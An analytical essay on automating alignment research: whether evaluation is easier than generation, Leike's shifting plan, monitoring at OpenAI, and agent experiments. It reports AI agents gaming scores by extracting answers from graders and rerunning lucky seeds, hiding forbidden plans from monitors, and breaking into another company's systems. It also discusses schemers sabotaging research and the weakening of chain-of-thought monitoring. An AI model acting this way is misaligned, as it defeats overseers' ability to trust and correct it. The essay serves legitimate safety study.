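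One problem with this standard is that experts disagree about who the top experts are. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people in the effective altruism movement have argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Christiano, though both are human and, by his account, honest. If they can't settle that, Yudkowsky says, they have little chance of checking the work of an alien mind that may be lying. Carlsmith adds that if the disagreement would persist even after vastly more research, an automated researcher as good as the best people might not be enough.

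### Automating the testable work first

Carlsmith proposes starting with the empirical work, where people have the best chance of evaluating the results, and then using the automated researchers to help with the conceptual work. He suggests several ways they could help:

- They could run the test with damaged answers on philosophical arguments, to see which methods of AI-assisted review catch the errors.
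- They could build simulated societies, ask other AI systems to forecast what will happen in them, and then run the simulations to check.
- They could study the internals of models on a far larger scale than people can.
- They could invent new methods of oversight, which people could then test.

This approach uses experiments to improve the judges, so nobody has to judge a conceptual argument at the start. It depends on the improvement carrying over outside the experiments. A forecaster who does well in a simulated society, for example, may do worse in the real one.

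Carlsmith is optimistic partly because companies want AI to cure diseases and plan business strategy, and they will have to solve similar evaluation problems to do that. But he warns that automation of the other sciences may come too late to help with alignment, and that mistakes in those fields may do less damage. He adds that conceptual research might be easier to automate than empirical research because nobody has to wait for an experiment to finish. He had found current models helpful in his own thinking about philosophical questions.

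If the researchers might be schemers, he would be more willing to use them for empirical work than for conceptual work, though he would treat this as a last resort. He asks whether a team of Einsteins could have led physics down the wrong path while other physicists watched for sabotage. He leaves the question open, but thinks experiments limit a saboteur's options more than verbal argument does.

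The plan also depends on how much conceptual work people must do before they have an automated researcher. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that reaching this stage won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test, though he expects that building a safe superintelligence will. Some people argue that aligning a superintelligence takes extremely deep understanding, like the understanding rocket engineers have of rockets. He agrees, but asks how much of the research behind rockets and nuclear reactors was impossible to check by experiment or proof.

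One commenter on the essay saw this as an important point of disagreement, and also worried that Carlsmith was unclear about which alignment work would happen before the automated researcher existed and which after. The commenter argued that if people remained a necessary part of the process, they would limit how quickly a company could turn computing power into alignment research. Carlsmith replied that people could review the work as it appeared and step in only when they found a problem, which he thought would still allow a great increase in speed. But this depends on reviewers being able to find the problems, and he expects that to be hardest in conceptual work.

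On AXRP, Filan's podcast, Leike set a target of automating 99 to 99.9 per cent of tasks, which could be out of reach if conceptual work is left to people. If conceptual research takes up a tenth of the field's working time and people must keep doing it without AI help, total output can grow at most tenfold, however fast the rest becomes. If AI assistance halved the time people spend on it, the limit would rise to twentyfold.

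## How the argument changed after the team was dissolved

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever announced on 14 May that he was leaving the company, and Leike resigned within hours. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Three days later, Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities for some time, and that it should put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models. He said OpenAI had let safety come second to new products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

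The last complaint fits Fortune's report that the team never received the promised 20 per cent. Fortune's sources said OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. In December 2023, Leike was still citing the compute OpenAI had committed as a resource for his plan.

OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other teams. Schulman, who had co-written the August 2022 plan, took charge of alignment but left in August 2024 for Anthropic, a rival company. Leike had gone there in late May, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes him as leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team. He says his own team studies how to align an automated alignment researcher, which continues the 2022 plan's goal.

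### Generalisation as a second source of supervision

Leike's argument had begun to change before he left OpenAI. The Superalignment plan had already brought in generalisation, which he had wanted to rely on as little as possible. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, published on 20 December 2023, Leike (2023) explained how generalisation fitted with AI-assisted evaluation. He wrote that either method would be enough by itself if it worked perfectly, but that in practice he expected to combine them. For example, people could rate outputs with the help of AI assistants, and the strongest available model could learn from those ratings and then act as the reward model.

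Leike also looked to generalisation for tasks on which evaluation isn't easier than generation. A year earlier, he had proposed throwing away work that people couldn't evaluate. Generalisation offered a way to use some of it, but this required what Leike called a "leap of faith". He thought a superhuman model would probably understand when people had stopped checking, and that this would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. He said he was not a fan of taking that leap, and preferred to use generalisation to check a model trained by other means or to reduce the number of human ratings needed.

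Another safeguard was to compare a model's claims with each other and with other evidence. Its answer to a question should match its answer when the question is reworded, the answers of copies trained on human labels, and whatever researchers can learn from its inner workings. Leike argued that each added check raises the ability a model needs to lie consistently. With enough checks, a model would need more ability than the best models have. It is hard to know when there are enough, because a model that could lie consistently enough would pass every check.

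The December 2023 post also estimated how much the advantage of evaluation over generation would help. Leike compared models by the computing power used in their initial training on text. He wanted methods that could align a model up to four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) beyond human level on this measure. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one of the four, and the advantage of evaluation might cover at least one or two more. AI-assisted evaluation and other techniques would have to cover the rest. He put superintelligence at more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level, and left aligning it to the automated researchers.

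Leike had some data for his figure of four orders of magnitude, though he called it a rough guess. In the InstructGPT work, OpenAI had observed a gap of about two to three orders of magnitude between contractors' ability to write good answers and their ability to judge them. But those contractors were judging answers to customers' requests, most of which were easy to assess. Leike also warned that a model better than human researchers at every relevant skill would be far better at some of them, and so might be more than four orders of magnitude away.

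Leike's example from alignment research was weak-to-strong generalisation. He said he probably would not have come up with the idea, but when Collin Burns proposed it, the team quickly saw that it was worth pursuing. This is good evidence that experts can recognise a promising direction faster than they can invent one. However, the team needed experiments to find out how well the idea worked, and by July 2024 Leike was reporting that it did not work that well on the tasks he cared about.

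### From judging answers to catching deception

In a talk two months after he left OpenAI, Leike repeated that evaluation is easier than generation, "in particular for alignment research". He described a sequence of methods, each of which should let people train a more capable automated researcher than the last: human examples, human evaluation, AI assistants and generalisation. The system would only need to be slightly smarter than people, and aligned enough for them to trust its work.

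He also made what he called a bold claim about deception. Elicitation means getting a model to use its full abilities on a task, and Leike argued that solving it would solve much of the problem of deceptive models as well. He gave three reasons:

- Companies use models to score other models in training and to monitor them afterwards. If the scoring and monitoring models used their full abilities, the others could get away with less.
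- A model that puts all its ability into the assigned task has none left for plotting. Leike admitted that a model could still behave well almost all the time and wait for a rare opportunity, though it would have to spend some ability on deciding when to act.
- Researchers could deliberately train a model to deceive, see whether their defences caught it, and improve the defences if they didn't.

The first reason contains a new version of the evaluation claim, that detecting bad behaviour is easier than producing it. If so, a monitor can catch a model of similar ability. This is a separate question from whether people can recognise good alignment research. The monitor would also face the same disadvantage as any judge who has to search for a deliberately hidden flaw.

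### Leike's position in 2026

In *Alignment is not solved*, published on 22 January 2026, Leike wrote that he had never been more optimistic about alignment, mainly because Claude models were behaving better. Anthropic measured this mainly by automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to get the model under test to misbehave and another scores the exchange. On this measure, which Leike called very imperfect, the models of late 2025 did much better than those released that May. But he cautioned that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models wrote. Once people could no longer do so, he expected alignment work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

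AI-assisted evaluation had made less progress. Leike's team had spent much of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, with little success. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable labels didn't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve. Leike acknowledged that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task.

By the reasoning of 2022, this would have been a serious setback, because AI-assisted ratings were supposed to provide the training signal for the automated researcher. Leike now thought the plan could go ahead without solving fuzzy tasks in general. He wanted to start with areas where researchers can measure progress. They can score methods for scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation by the share of the performance gap each one recovers, and they can use automated audits to measure how aligned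 a company's products are. In other areas, researchers could write a list of marking criteria and revise it until it was hard to exploit.

This raises the problem of generalisation again in another form. If an automated researcher invents a method that recovers much of the gap on tasks with known answers, people still have to decide whether it will work on tasks without them.

Leike also changed his mind about which work needed automating. In 2023 he saw his team's job as automating the decisions about what research to do. In 2026 he wrote that decisions based on research taste took a very small part of his team's time, and that automating the engineering would bring great gains even if people kept making those decisions. If automated researchers had poor taste, they could try many directions, discard the uninteresting results and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. But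 time spent is a poor guide to importance, because one bad decision about direction can waste all the engineering that follows it.

Leike argued that people could make the remaining judgements because the first system would only be at human level. They would be able to read and understand its work because alignment research is their own field. This is close to the strong version of his 2022 claim, which he thought unlikely to be true at the time. He also said the goal was a model aligned enough that his team would trust it more than themselves to do the research well. Part of the assurance would therefore come from evidence about the model rather than about its results.

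One reader replied that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas automated researchers built on the same model would tend to make the same ones. The reader also said that research involves small judgements at every stage, even about what to plot on a chart, so people can't separate them out and check them. The first point weakens Leike's proposal to repeat experiments, because repetition removes chance errors but not a design flaw that every copy of a model overlooks.

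### Caution inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy that depends less on evaluating research. It compares safeguards to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and audit it with many largely independent methods, such as examining its inner workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. The strategy is meant for systems at about the level of human experts, which would take on the first alignment projects that people can't closely supervise. Developers who follow it largely give up on arguing from principles, with high confidence, that a model is safe.

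A successful audit is weaker evidence that a model is aligned when more training attempts fail. Suppose audits catch nine misaligned models in ten and never flag a good one. If one training attempt in ten goes wrong, about 1 per cent of the models that pass are misaligned, compared with about 47 per cent if nine in ten go wrong. Repeated attempts can also favour models that happen to evade the audits. Anthropic thinks developers might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm if they have excellent versions of all the methods, but that a handful of attempts could be enough to cause failure if they have only two or three methods.

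Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, was more worried about future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he agreed that current models are mostly well aligned, but thought they gave little evidence about future ones because people could still catch misbehaviour by reading what a model had done. People overseeing a system smarter than themselves, he argued, would have no reliable way to find the right answer. He was most concerned about training models to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a business, because this rewards gaining resources and influence. At the start of 2024 he had put the chance of such training leading to catastrophic misalignment at 20 to 25 per cent, and in 2025 he wrote that developers had hardly begun it.

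Hubinger called automating alignment research "a very good plan", but gave reasons why people must still work on the hardest problems themselves:

- Automation will be gradual, so people will probably still be doing much of the work when the hard problems arrive.
- Aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of them.
- People who haven't worked on the hard problems won't know what to build the automated researcher for, and can't give it useful feedback.
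- There may be too little time to leave everything to the end, especially if companies are racing.

The point about feedback matters for Leike's claim because, if people learn to judge research by doing it, they will gradually become worse judges once they hand over the work. Hubinger also thought that checking behaviour would get steadily harder, and placed more hope in interpretability. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned during a test, but he saw no clear reason why it would be better at doing so without thinking about the test.

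Optimists replied that each generation can supervise the next, since a new model is less capable than its predecessor for most of its training. Hubinger answered that the gap between generations keeps growing. Others objected that whether the gap is growing depends on how capability is measured, since the length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially while some indices of their general ability have risen almost linearly. Neither directly measures how hard it is to supervise a model. Hubinger's main fear was that a misaligned model would sabotage safety research and align its successor with itself. He thought some sabotage, such as reversing a plus or minus sign in an experiment, would take little reasoning.

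### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI still plans to automate its research. *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, says that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The automated alignment researcher, which was the goal in 2023, is now one use of a general researcher that OpenAI also wants for making AI more capable.

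People still choose the research priorities at OpenAI and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Very little of the text that its coding agents produced was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In mid-August, agents did 3.1 working days of work for every day worked by a person, far less than the thousands of years of research a week that Leike had imagined. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement by AI safely.

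Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave a fuller account of alignment on the same day in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He called generalisation the fundamental challenge because models increasingly face situations unlike those in their training. He thought that testing whether alignment methods had worked was arguably more important than the methods themselves, because there was no satisfactory theory of generalisation. He described two main kinds of alignment training, in one of which graders, usually AI systems themselves, score a model's actions against written principles. He did not discuss whether research is easier to evaluate than to produce.

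OpenAI's main bet is monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The company rewards the results of this reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Reading the reasoning can help people judge work they couldn't judge from the result alone. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on this monitoring for several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and at solving problems without writing out any reasoning.

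The separation has also failed by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, AI graders affected the rewards for written reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI investigated whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. The reviewer was an outsider judging a company's safety evidence, but relied partly on discussions with OpenAI's staff.

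In July 2026 OpenAI also described a monitor that can pause an agent's long-running session and ask the user whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Because the test used known failures, it gives less assurance about new kinds of failure.

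That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki wrote that they had respected a rule against manipulating people but had clearly gone beyond their task in other ways. OpenAI paused some of its training. It also delayed its largest planned run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The delay depended on evidence about the model's behaviour and the security around it, not on an evaluation of alignment research.

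Pachocki wanted companies to build up safety cases for more capable systems, and outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce common standards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the decision inside the company. An internal group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. In the 2023 Superalignment announcement, OpenAI had promised evidence that would convince the wider research community. Outside auditors could serve the same purpose if they had enough access and could stop a company from going ahead.

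| Text | Date | Form of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* | December 2022 | Evaluation is easier than generation as "a very general principle"; rely on generalisation as little as possible |
| OpenAI, *Introducing Superalignment* | July 2023 | AI-assisted evaluation and generalisation together; the principle itself goes unstated |
| Leike, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* | December 2023 | Easier evaluation is worth at least one or two orders of magnitude; generalisation can cover the exceptions |
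| Leike, conference talk | July 2024 | Evaluation is easier than generation, especially for alignment research |
| Anthropic, *Putting up Bumpers* | 2025 | Developers can detect misalignment in a human-level system and correct it |
| Hubinger | November 2025 | Automation is a good plan, but people can't reliably check systems smarter than themselves |
| Leike, *Alignment is not solved* | January 2026 | Start where progress is measurable; people can understand the work of a human-level researcher |
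| Pachocki | September 2026 | Monitoring, safety cases and outside enforcement; no claim that evaluation is easier |

### Critics who reject the plan altogether

Some critics think none of these changes helps. They argue that a company that plans to have AI solve alignment has admitted that it can't solve the problem itself, and that it is using a method nobody has used before on a problem of unknown difficulty, where failure could be catastrophic. One critic compared this to planning a moon landing before the invention of metalworking and taking comfort in having moved from maple rockets to oak ones.

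These critics recognise one serious defence, that if a careful company holds back, a less careful one will build superintelligence by worse methods. They reply that companies which believe this should say publicly that their plan is dangerously risky and that they would prefer a global halt. Pachocki did part of this when he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But he still wanted to build the automated researcher, partly because he thought powerful, aligned AI was needed to defend against dangerous systems.

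Yudkowsky also disputes how well aligned existing models are. Hubinger guessed that Claude 3 Opus, if it could reflect on its values at length, would end up with values about as good as an ordinary person's. Yudkowsky put it at no more than a millionth of the way there. If he is right, the good behaviour that encourages Leike is not a sign that a model can be trusted with alignment research. Leike replies to such pessimism that progress has been gradual, so researchers can improve their safeguards with each new model. According to Transformer, Yudkowsky and others still fear there isn't enough time.

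The general objection to untried methods applies whether or not evaluation is easier than generation. It would also apply to a plan in which people did all the research, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence by any method. It is therefore an argument against building superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe. Leike's claim matters most to those who expect companies to build it anyway, or who think that human researchers would take too long without AI.

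## What automated alignment research has shown so far

By 2026, AI agents were doing some alignment research. An agent is a language model that can run code, search the web and work for days with little or no instruction. Researchers could therefore test Leike's claim on alignment research instead of on summaries and short programs. How hard the agents' work was to judge depended mostly on whether the problem came with a score.

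### Ten faults with a numerical score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known faults of language models to fix. They included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), lying under pressure, and obeying harmful requests when tricked. For each fault, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and proposed another.

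The score came from three to five standard tests of the fault. For each test, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an agent could not do well by improving on one test and ignoring the others. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one more test secret.

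On the secret test, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten faults. The improvement also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and it mostly held in automated audits of up to five turns. When the agents optimised for only one test, their methods did not carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours per idea. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

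This comparison favours the agents because the human researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the highest of many noisy scores is biased upwards. They see the result as a case for dividing the work rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the tests, agents would search for methods, and people would then refine what the agents find.

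Programs and AI graders did the scoring, so nobody had to read a proposal and decide whether it was promising. People chose and validated the tests beforehand. Chen and colleagues picked these problems partly because they don't depend on open-ended human judgement, which makes them safer to automate. Their results support Leike's 2026 proposal to start where progress is measurable, but they are not evidence that people can judge alignment research that lacks a score.

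In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Leike's plan depends on a similar step, in which one generation of AI aligns the next. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score directly, whereas in the main experiments the audit was a separate test. The result also covers only the ten faults that the researchers already knew to measure.

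### Agents that gamed the score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues at Anthropic asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a problem that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI. The Anthropic team scored each method by what share it recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels.

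Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 of it in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Burns and colleagues had usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap on a similar task.

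The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was often the right one, so they could ignore the weak model's labels.
- On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which also made the weak model unnecessary.
- They trained the same method many times with different random numbers and kept the version with the luckiest score.
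- They extracted right answers from the scoring system. They submitted both possible answers to a question in turn, left all their other answers unchanged and saw which one raised the score.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Because the agents could check their scores as often as they liked, the researchers conceded that their test set had in effect become part of the training process. The 0.97 figure therefore probably overstates how well the method would do on new data.

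The researchers tested two of the agents' ideas on other tasks. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming. They then tried one of the top ideas on Anthropic's own training systems with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspected that they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge properly, but they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

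Wen and colleagues reported spending "far less time understanding and verifying" the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them, which bears directly on Leike's claim, but they gave no figures. Their task was easier than judging an untested proposal, because they already knew from the score which methods seemed to work and had to find out why and whether the agent had cheated. They expected that training agents only on outcomes would eventually produce solutions that are hard to verify, and suggested also training agents to produce work that people can understand.

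The August study had stronger defences against cheating. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they could not extract the answers in the same way. Before each run, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model. After the run, another monitor read everything the agent had done, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score. In others, it had imitated the format of a test or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

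The 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitors found. The same model did the research, checked the code and confirmed the cheating, so it may have missed kinds of cheating it doesn't recognise. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could select favourable runs or tamper with the scoring.

The two studies had different results on whether agents need people to set their direction. In April, nine agents progressed faster when each began with a different broad direction; without those directions, they converged on a few ideas. In August, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. If the later result holds, it supports Leike's view that research taste matters less than he once thought, at least where an agent can try 150 ideas and see a score for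 each.

### Papers that the original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without a score. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

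One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers. This question is close to alignment research because a model's personality can affect whether it cheats in training. The other question was how to detect automatically when a model that analyses tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality got 2 and the one on the alarm got 1, and both reviewers were confident or certain. Their reasons concerned the reasoning more than the engineering:

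- The agent had picked five personality traits by hand, and its results did not hold when it added more.
- It measured a trait partly by counting words associated with it, after training the model on text full of such words. The measure could therefore show success whether or not the model's personality had changed in any deeper way.
- For the alarm, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
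- The alarm it recommended instead closely resembled published methods.
- Both papers were so dense that the reviewers struggled to tell which findings mattered.

The agent did all the engineering itself, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers thought its first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But it tested those ideas on small or artificial data, gave up on them within hours and then defended a weaker claim. It spent less than half of its model budget on each paper. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same problems.

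Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because in-depth grading required experts to spend "days on the review". These experts had spent months researching the same questions, so judging was still much faster for them than doing the research, but it was not much faster than the agent. If a review takes two days and an agent writes a paper in six, three agents working continuously would occupy one expert full time. The reviewers could also judge well because they had done the research first. The reviewer of the alarm paper knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so he could tell that the paper was right about this but that its conclusion was unjustified. Someone without that experience might have accepted both.

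The agent could also ask AI systems to review its drafts. A copy of the agent that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the same faults as the human experts, but it usually called the papers "weak rejects" and listed serious faults among many minor ones. The agent responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. One outside AI review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent cited this recommendation in its final report.

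Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a gap between generating and verifying, because the AI reviewers recognised that the papers were weak even though the agents could not write better ones. Leike's claim predicts this pattern. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, and a test of the claim would need to include good papers too.

Their evidence has other limits. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the project's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They plan to repeat the tests with more papers and newer models, which may do better.

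### AI systems as reviewers

If experts need days to judge a paper, the plan needs AI reviewers that can do much of the work. The evidence suggests they find real problems, but not always the ones people would find. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8 per cent were correct. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83 per cent of the same parts of a paper as a human panel, but made only 46 per cent of the same specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also repeated each other's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did, so a second or third AI reviewer adds less than another person would.

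AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews alongside human ones in 2026. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9 per cent of the authors and reviewers who answered a survey found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4 per cent thought the reviews had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8 per cent said that an AI review had changed their view of the paper.

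AI reviewers do much worse when somebody is trying to fool them. *BadScientist* (2025) describes an agent that wrote papers with fabricated results. AI reviewers often noticed signs of fabrication but recommended acceptance anyway. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), they accepted up to 82 per cent of the fabricated papers. Asking a model to look for fabrication helped only a little. One detector built on OpenAI's o3 model caught 82 per cent of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45 per cent of the others. If people accepted every paper it didn't flag, they would accept 55 per cent of the sound papers and 18 per cent of the fabricated ones, a ratio of about 3 to 1. If only one proposal in 1,000 is good, that ratio would have to be 999 to 1 for an accepted proposal to be as likely good as bad.

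Those tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But even a better model is at a disadvantage if it reads only the paper it is reviewing. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that such a reviewer would have no way to notice if an agent invented all the results of its additional experiments. In Litvak's test with planted errors, every AI system also missed the omissions.

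### Records of the work and written reasoning

Reviewers do better when they can see how an agent got its results. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden methodological flaws in research by AI systems. The auditors were right 53.7 per cent of the time when they had only the paper, little better than guessing, and 81.5 per cent of the time when they had the files from the work itself. It also cites a study by Beel and colleagues, who found wrong or invented numbers in four of the seven papers an AI system had produced.

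An agent's written reasoning is especially useful because it can reveal what the agent intended. In the August study, one agent justified resubmitting an unchanged method by calling the score "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Another discussed how to describe its data so that the monitor would not recognise a copy of the test. A reviewer who saw only the final code might have mistaken the resubmission for an ordinary repeat and the match with the test for a coincidence.

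This works only while agents write down what they are planning, and according to Pachocki in September 2026, OpenAI can rely on that less and less. The agents in the August study had little reason to hide their reasoning, so their openness is weak evidence of how a system would behave if it knew people were reading its reasoning and wanted to deceive them.

Reading the reasoning also helps less with honest mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues went through their agents' records and found no serious attempt to misrepresent results. Assistants created by the main agent misreported their findings five times, and the main agent caught all five. The main agent sincerely reported its own failures but drew the wrong conclusion from them, so a monitor looking for bad intentions would find nothing wrong. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors of this kind, which neither people nor AI systems notice,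 because they could make a company confident in an alignment method that doesn't work.

### Human review as the bottleneck

More records give reviewers more to read, and companies that use AI to write software already have more than their staff can review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. By April 2026, AI had written about 90 per cent of new pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many as in early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

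| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewers approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

The company kept up by moving much of the checking to AI, with no obvious damage. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, and quick follow-up fixes did not become noticeably more common. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. Software also has tests, and users who complain when it breaks. If an alignment team responded to a growing pile of proposals in the same way, careful reviews would probably disappear first, and the team might have no equivalent of a bug report to show what those reviews would have caught.

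Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder. Leike anticipated this limit when he argued that tasks left to people would hold back everything else. Research often takes longer to check than code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an attempt to rebuild the methods of 255 machine learning papers from their text alone, which succeeded for 63.5 per cent. It also cites trials in which training reviewers did little to help them find planted errors, and concludes that the scarce resource is the attention needed to decide which results to trust.

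Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers used to treat a long, polished paper as a sign of careful work because writing one took months. AI can now produce such a paper quickly, so reviewers have to judge the research itself. He expects AI to end up reviewing what AI writes, because it produces text faster than people can read it.

### The companies' own measurements

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a goal its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the previous October. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Unlike the questions in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, these tasks have already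 been defined by somebody else. OpenAI measured its own progress, and no outside group has confirmed the claim.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day an agent spends on a failed experiment adds as much to this kind of measure as a day spent on a useful result.

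In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This includes work that people supervise. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate depends on AI systems being good judges of research. Its evidence on narrower tasks is easier to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a public test of whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later.

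These figures measure how much work agents do and how well they do it when the right answer is available. Neither OpenAI's workday count nor Anthropic's index measures how often people accepted a result that later turned out to be wrong, and Leike's argument about precision depends on that error rate.
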